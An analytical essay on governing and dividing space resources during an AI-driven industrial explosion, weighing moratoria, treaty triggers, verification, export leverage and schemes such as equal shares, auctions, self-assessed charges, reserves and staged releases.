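It helps to agree on limits early, while nobody knows who will win. According to Vitoloni's law thesis, *From the Romans to the Stars* (2024), the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty wanted it in force before anyone walked on the Moon. They succeeded, but Vitoloni considers a new space treaty unlikely in the present political climate. The seabed convention also came early, but that was not enough to bind the United States.

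The seabed convention might have done better if it had kept more of its benefits for members. A lunar agreement could offer benefits such as shared landing beacons, insurance and buyers who recognise title to the ice only to states that accept its limits. These would matter to a company that wanted to sell ice, but much less to one whose robots used everything they mined, so a leader that needed no customers would have less to lose by leaving the agreement.

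Outsiders also need to see what the leader is doing. This is easier for factories and mines than for AI research, because large machines are hard to hide. MacAskill suggests that the United States and China could each pledge to limit how much new power generation they build each year, and check on each other. Faster growth would require more frequent inspections. A yearly visit might be enough for factories that doubled once a year, but if they doubled every month, inspectors might discover a violation too late to do anything about it.

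Someone must also be able to penalize a leader that breaks the rules. Whoever controls launches can do this, since a rocket on the ground is much easier to stop than a robot on an asteroid. A government can refuse to license a company's launch, or attach conditions to it. But this does not restrain a government that controls the launches itself, and rivals may find another way to reach space. In the early 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

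An American actor far ahead in AI would need supplies that other countries partly control. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, materials from Japan and machines from the Netherlands. MacAskill expects these countries to have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, because replacing their factories would take years. The Dutch government could allow exports of those machines only if the buyer promised to leave part of the solar system to others and accepted inspections. It would have to set these terms before the buyer's own AI and robots learned to build the machines.

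## How and when could the resources be divided?

If the Dutch government made a buyer promise to leave part of the solar system to others, somebody would still have to decide which part, who should get it and when. Governments could fix the shares now, or forbid claims for a while and decide later. Waiting would give people time to learn more before they commit, but it could reward anyone who breaks the agreement to wait.

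### The case for waiting

Pultarova (2026), in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*, reported in November that researchers want a moratorium on lunar industry. They fear that moving too fast could irreversibly damage the Moon's environment and hide valuable scientific evidence. For example, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford warns in Science Focus' *Secrets of our Moon could be lost forever* that rocket exhaust and dust could contaminate the ice in the dark craters before anyone has examined it in its original state.

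A full moratorium may not be necessary to protect the evidence. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why scientists are calling for the moon to be better protected* describes a 2024 proposal to set aside only the sites that matter most to astronomy. *Space Sustainability* (2026) concludes that careful guidelines on issues such as cleanliness and the disposal of old spacecraft can prevent irreversible damage, although few disposal guidelines exist for lunar missions so far. These measures would cost companies much less than a moratorium. But they would not affect who ends up with the sunlit ridge, since a lander that meets the cleanliness guidelines can still occupy it.

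A rush could also make later agreements harder. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, if rival groups settle space without governance, it may be much harder for humanity to ban a dangerous weapon, or to stop and reflect before doing something hard to reverse. The Forethought proposal to put an AI guard on every interstellar probe gives another reason to wait. It suggests holding the probes back until people have thought carefully about the guards' rules, and perhaps until technology is almost fully developed, when people would know better which dangers the guards must prevent.

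In the Forethought essay on seizers keepers, MacAskill lists several ways to delay dividing space resources. Governments could ban the ownership or use of some types or amounts of these resources, or require many countries to approve each claim. The rules could cover launches into orbit, the rest of the solar system, or only other stars. He also suggests allowing travel beyond the solar system only if inspectors verify that its purpose is scientific. That exception would need tight limits, because a scientific instrument can occupy a site as effectively as a mine can, as the wire telescope on the lunar ridge showed. A probe that could build a telescope at another star could probably also build a factory there.

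### Triggers and expiry dates

Governments may accept a strict rule more easily if it doesn't apply yet. MacAskill suggests it could take effect when the space economy is worth 1 per cent of Earth's, or when an intelligence explosion begins.

The 1 per cent trigger needs a careful definition. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, valued the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, which is already about half of 1 per cent of world output. But much of that money pays for services on Earth, such as satellite television and navigation. A trigger meant for mining and off-world factories should count only what they produce, which is close to nothing today.

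Even a well-defined trigger might leave little time for negotiation. A space economy that started at 1 per cent of the Earth's present output and doubled every year would match that output in less than seven years. If it doubled every month, it would take less than seven months. The UN's working group on space resources got five years just to recommend principles. The trigger should therefore bring into force a rule that has already been agreed, because talks that began only then would probably end too late.

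The Moon Agreement calls only for talks once exploitation is about to become feasible. O'Brien argues in *Beyond UNISPACE* that the boom in space start-ups shows the time for those talks has come. A trigger based on a figure outsiders could check, such as the tonnes mined in a year, would be harder to dispute than one based on feasibility.

MacAskill supports expiry clauses by quoting a letter in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill adds that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If AI systems did a century's worth of thinking in one year, a 20-year law could be badly out of date long before it ended. A limit on claims should not expire this way, since a leader with enough computers could do enough computation alone to end it.

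### What waiting costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom pointed out that stars are pouring energy that settlers could use into empty space. He estimated that about 100 trillion potential human lives are lost for each second we delay settling our local supercluster of galaxies. Someone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing will not see this as bad. But Bostrom recommended caution even to those who do. The resources will last for billions of years, so he reckoned that cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

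The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that we lose about one part in five billion of the reachable universe this way each year. A rough calculation gives the same answer. The reachable region has a radius of about 16 billion light-years, which shrinks by about one light-year a year, and a sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast, in percentage terms, as its radius.

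If the region contains 20 billion galaxies, we lose about four a year. In a pause of a century we would lose 400, or one in 50 million. The fraction of starlight wasted during the pause would be similarly small, since a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years. If a century of thought improved the use of what remained by only 0.001 per cent, the gain would be 500 times the loss of galaxies.

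Delay does more harm when the resources are closer to Earth. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, putting off a lunar mine for ten years reduces the present value of its income by 61 per cent, which could easily drive away investors. A ban on using the Sun's output beyond Earth would have little effect at first, because energy use on Earth still has a lot of room to grow. But if energy use doubled every year, the ban would start to hold back growth within about 13 years. MacAskill considers that an advantage, because it would slow an industrial explosion that he thinks could be dangerously fast, though someone who wanted the energy to cure diseases or end poverty might disagree.

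A single waiting period for all resources would therefore make little sense. Governments could delay claims to other galaxies for a century and lose almost nothing, while still allowing small mines on the Moon.

### Who gains from a pause

The bigger danger is that somebody breaks the agreement. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, its author suggests that starting an industrial explosion in space before anyone else might pay off in the long run, because growth on Earth will eventually reach a limit. A pause makes this more tempting because the resources are still available to take. If factories doubled every year and rivals took a year to respond, the country that broke the pause could end up with two-thirds of the solar system.

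MacAskill describes similar agreements to slow AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is tempted to cheat even though both would prefer that neither did. He is more hopeful when each country can see what the other is doing and respond. Rocket launches are hard to hide, which could help countries monitor an agreement about space.

A pause also helps whoever is behind. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that China would accept a joint slowdown in AI partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. The United States may be less willing to sign a pause in space for the same reason. Alexander also expects that a fifty-year AI agreement would probably collapse. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If a pause in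 space is likely to collapse eventually, governments should use the time to agree on a division.

They would have to do so with little experience of working together. According to Mehta, an American law called the Wolf Amendment prevents NASA from collaborating meaningfully with China, and Thailand is one of very few countries to have joined both the Artemis Accords and China's Moon base project. Diplomats can still negotiate under the law, but it keeps apart many of the engineers who would know how to check both sides' compliance.

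### Equal shares and their price

The most ambitious recent plan for dividing the universe is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and people then start to divide up the stars. Most of this plan appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the group worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

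In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim to part of the universe and can sell it, but settlers may not practise slavery or torture. The epilogue also describes a plan to give a tenth of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement considers making people wait before they sell their claims, and releasing the resources gradually, with a tenth now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium.

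Nobody knows what a galaxy would sell for, but a rough upper limit is easy to calculate. The world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, and the reachable universe contains matter equivalent to about 20 billion Milky Way-sized galaxies. If people valued all those galaxies together as highly as the world's assets, each galaxy would cost $25,000. An equal share for each of eight billion people would be 2.5 galaxies, worth $62,500. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of 10 billion galaxies, each galaxy would cost twice as much but everyone would get half as many, so a share would still be worth $62,500.

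Someone with $500 billion could then buy out eight million people and own 20 million galaxies, which is still only a thousandth of the total. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion of the scenario on the Alignment Forum, one commenter doubts that the world has enough money to buy out more than a small minority of people. This is correct at the upper limit, because buying everyone's share would take all the wealth in the world.

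The price could be much lower, though. Most galaxies would take millions or billions of years to reach, and a buyer might doubt that anyone would uphold the title for so long. If all the galaxies were worth only 1 per cent of the world's assets, a share would cost $625. The same $500 billion would then buy the shares of 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. A later government might consider such a cheap sale unfair and cancel it, and buyers who expected that would offer even less.

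### Whether people should be able to sell

Critics of the epilogue object that free trade in shares would turn the distribution of wealth at the time AGI arrives into permanent inequality across the universe. They compare it with Russia's privatisation of state companies. In 1992 the government began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares or sell. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of Russian industry.

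Vouchers were only part of the reason. Managers and workers could buy large stakes in their own companies on favourable terms. In 1995, some of the biggest oil and metals companies went to tycoons through a separate scheme, in which banks lent the government money and took shares as security. Still, the vouchers show that handing out equal shares achieves little if people need cash and cannot judge what the shares are worth. For someone living on $8 a day, $62,500 is more than 21 years' income. Even $625 is 11 weeks' income, which could be hard to refuse.

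*AI 2040* assumes that people will be much richer by then. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario includes a citizen's dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person a year in 2035, so nobody receiving it would have to sell a galaxy to pay for food. This answers the comparison with Russia well, though the rich could still buy far more than anyone else. The critics also think that galaxies differ from luxuries, because a second mansion adds little to a comfortable life, while more energy might keep a mind running for longer. Someone with 1,000 galaxies could perhaps live 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

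If people expect permanent shares to be based on their wealth when AGI arrives, they also have a reason to grab as much as possible first and to fight safety measures that might delay their reward. The supplement raises a similar concern about dividing resources by bargaining power, which could lead people to compete for position during the intelligence explosion when they should be cooperating to reduce its risks.

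One remedy is to forbid people from selling their shares, borrowing against them or leasing them for 1,000 years. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits. But a ban would leave some people stuck with shares they do not want. A person who never leaves Earth could use solar energy or metals from nearby, but many galaxies are so far away that nothing sent back from them would ever arrive, so owning one would only let that person decide what happens there.

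A ban on sales would also have to restrict some promises about how owners use their resources. If a billionaire pays someone to do whatever he says with her galaxy, he has more or less bought it. But banning all such promises would prevent useful cooperation. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues for distributing power widely, because many owners can agree to pay for things that all of them value.

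Suppose each person can spend some energy on a private project, which gives them 1 unit of benefit, or on a shared goal, such as preventing suffering, which gives everyone 0.01 units. People acting alone would choose their private projects. But if 1,000 people agreed to spend the energy on the shared goal, each would get 10 units. Ten people who made the same agreement would get only 0.1 units each, so they would do better with their private projects. Such agreements work only if people share some goals and can trust one another to keep the agreement.

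The law could let an owner lease out her share for a limited time and guarantee that she gets it back afterwards. That might work well for solar collectors near the Sun, which a tenant could use for twenty years. It would be less useful for a distant galaxy, because the tenant's probes would need millions of years to get there.

### Shares for states

Governments would be doing the negotiating, so they would probably prefer to give the shares to states. If the 193 members of the United Nations divided 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get about 104 million. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have roughly 10,000 galaxies per person, while India would have one for every 14 people. The Foresight Institute criticises the division of radio frequencies for the same reason, because giving every country one slot leaves small countries with a lot of bandwidth to sell.

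Dividing by population would be fairer to Indians, but it would also give China's government control of about 17 per cent of the galaxies, or 3.4 billion. If other states guaranteed that share forever, they might be guaranteeing a dictatorship over far more people than have ever lived. An AI guard that protected the state's property could end up protecting its rulers too.

A ban on slavery and torture would prevent some of the worst abuses. But in *AI 2040 Plan A*, commenters point out that brainwashing is harder to define, and that people could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful to a belief permanently. The supplement accepts that advanced AI might have to think hard to work out exactly what the bans should cover. Settlers could also have a right to leave, but that would not help them much if their ruler owned every star they could reach.

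Giving the shares to individuals would not fully solve this, because a government could force its citizens to use them as it wished. Some commenters also object to giving large parts of the universe to people with dogmatic religious or secular beliefs. Another commenter replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values will prevail, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than religious war. This seems a good reason to include people with very different beliefs, but it is a weaker reason to give a ruler power over people who do not share his beliefs.

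Leaving autocracies out would not work either, because China would have no reason to keep an agreement that gave it nothing. Its government might accept a fixed-term share, renewable only if settlers were given stronger rights. But the other states would need some way to enforce that condition once the settlers had left.

### Auctions with equal budgets or shared proceeds

Equal numbers of galaxies may not be equally good shares, because people want different things. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin addressed this problem in *What Is Equality?* (1981) by imagining shipwrecked people who divide up an uninhabited island by auction. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells, which nobody wants except for bidding. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells. Nobody then prefers another person's purchases to their own, because they could have bought the same things.

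Suppose Ann and Bob each have 100 points to spend on one nearby galaxy and four distant ones. Ann wants to visit her galaxies, so she values the nearby one ten times as highly as a distant one. Bob values all five equally. If the nearby galaxy costs 100 points and the others cost 25 each, Ann buys the nearby one and Bob buys the other four. Neither would want to swap, and both prefer what they bought to half of everything.

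If people bid with money, the richest can buy the most, and everyone else gets a share of the proceeds. At $25,000 a galaxy, the sale would pay $62,500 to each person. Such an auction is the same as giving everyone an equal share and making them sell it at once. If people were given tradable shares instead, they could refuse to sell, which matters if they expect the price to rise.

An auction for money could still work well for a few lunar sites, as long as more than one company could bid. The buyer would get a lease, and the money could help people now.

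### Charging for what people hold

A yearly charge, like the ground rent that left-libertarians favour, is hard to set when almost no one else could use the resource. The economist Arnold Harberger suggested letting owners declare the resource's value themselves, and Eric Posner and Glen Weyl developed the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). The owner pays a percentage of the declared value each year and must sell to anyone who offers that price.

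Suppose the charge is 5 per cent a year and a company values its lunar site at $100 million. If it declares that value, it pays $5 million a year. If it declares only $20 million, it saves $4 million a year but could have to sell the site for a fifth of what it is worth. Even a group of countries with no robots of their own could buy the site and rent it back to the company at a higher price, so this charge is harder to cheat than one based on what rival miners would pay. However, a rich rival could buy the site just to drive the company out, and a company that feared this might build less.

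Alaska puts part of its oil royalties into an investment fund, and since 1982 it has used the fund's earnings to pay residents a yearly dividend. Because the fund keeps the original money, the dividends can continue after the oil runs out. A similar fund could compensate people in the future for ice that a company uses up today. The Foresight Institute thinks the system works well in Alaska but warns that corruption or gaming could break it elsewhere. Politicians can also change the payments, as Alaska's governor did in 2016 when he cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money.

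### Keeping most of it back

Governments could also leave most resources out of the division. The World Economic Forum's *Forget the space race, a lunar gold rush is about to start* (2019) describes a proposal by Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan to use only one-eighth of the solar system's resources and keep the rest as wilderness, which people could explore but not exploit.

They chose one-eighth because it is only three doublings from the whole. If the use of space resources grew by 3.5 per cent a year, it would take about 400 years to reach one-eighth and then only another 60 to use up the rest. With AI there might be much less warning. Four hundred years at that rate is about 20 doublings, so an industry that doubled every year would reach one-eighth in about 20 years and use up the rest in another three. One-eighth of the solar system is still an enormous amount, and whoever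 got there first could take that entire eighth. A limit on total use would need a second rule to divide what people may use.

Releasing resources in stages would leave some for later generations to allocate. Critics of the *AI 2040* epilogue suggest allocating everything within 1,000 light-years now, and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later. The second and third shells would have seven and 19 times the volume of the first. Most of the decisions would then fall to people who had seen how the earlier ones turned out. There would be time to decide, because even probes travelling close to the speed of light would take 1,000 years to cross each shell.

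The weakness is that people could prepare for the next round by making more of themselves. Someone who made one digital copy and then doubled the number of copies every year would, after 33 years, have more copies than there are people alive today. Governments could count all of a person's copies as one claimant, but a person could also raise many children, or create many new minds, and make sure they all wanted the same things. This would be hard to prevent without interfering in how people bring up their families.

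Another option is to give every later share to the people on a fixed list and their descendants. This would remove the reward for having more descendants, but a child with nine siblings would inherit much less than an only child. It would also leave out digital minds not descended from anyone on the list.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Fairness | Incentive to race | Reversibility | Enforceability |
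|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares that people can sell | Equal at first, but may soon become unequal | People race to get rich before the shares go on sale | Low once shares have changed hands | Needs a register of people and protection for every owner |
| Equal shares that nobody can sell | Stays more equal, but some people cannot use their share | Low if governments fix the shares early | Moderate, since the original owners still hold them | Hard, because private promises can replace sales |
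| Shares for states | Depends on whether they count countries or people | Low between states if they agree early | Low, since governments rarely give up territory | Easier to negotiate, but may protect autocrats |
| Auction with shared proceeds | Pays everyone, but the rich get the resources | People race for money, and to be the only bidder | High for leases, low for permanent sales | Needs a seller that bidders accept |
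| Yearly charge on value | Pays everyone for as long as the owner holds the resource | Lower, because a larger holding costs more | High, since governments can change the rate | Needs someone who can collect from the strongest owner |
| Reserve | Leaves something for latecomers and for science | Remains for whatever is outside the reserve | High, because governments can open it later | Depends on keeping everyone out |
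| Release in stages | Gives later generations a say | People may compete to create more claimants | High for whatever nobody has received yet | Depends on keeping everyone out between stages |

A rule that is easy to reverse may also be easy for a powerful country to change in its own favour. If governments could raise the yearly charge when it turned out to be too low, a leading country that had grown stronger could press them to abolish it. Permanent shares would be safer from that pressure, but governments could not correct any mistakes in them.

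Reserves and staged releases avoid part of this problem because governments can correct a mistake without taking anything from an owner. They could give a tenth of the solar system's resources to individuals, see how many sold their shares and to whom, and then decide whether to allow sales of the next tenth. But this would work only if nobody could build on the remaining nine-tenths in the meantime.
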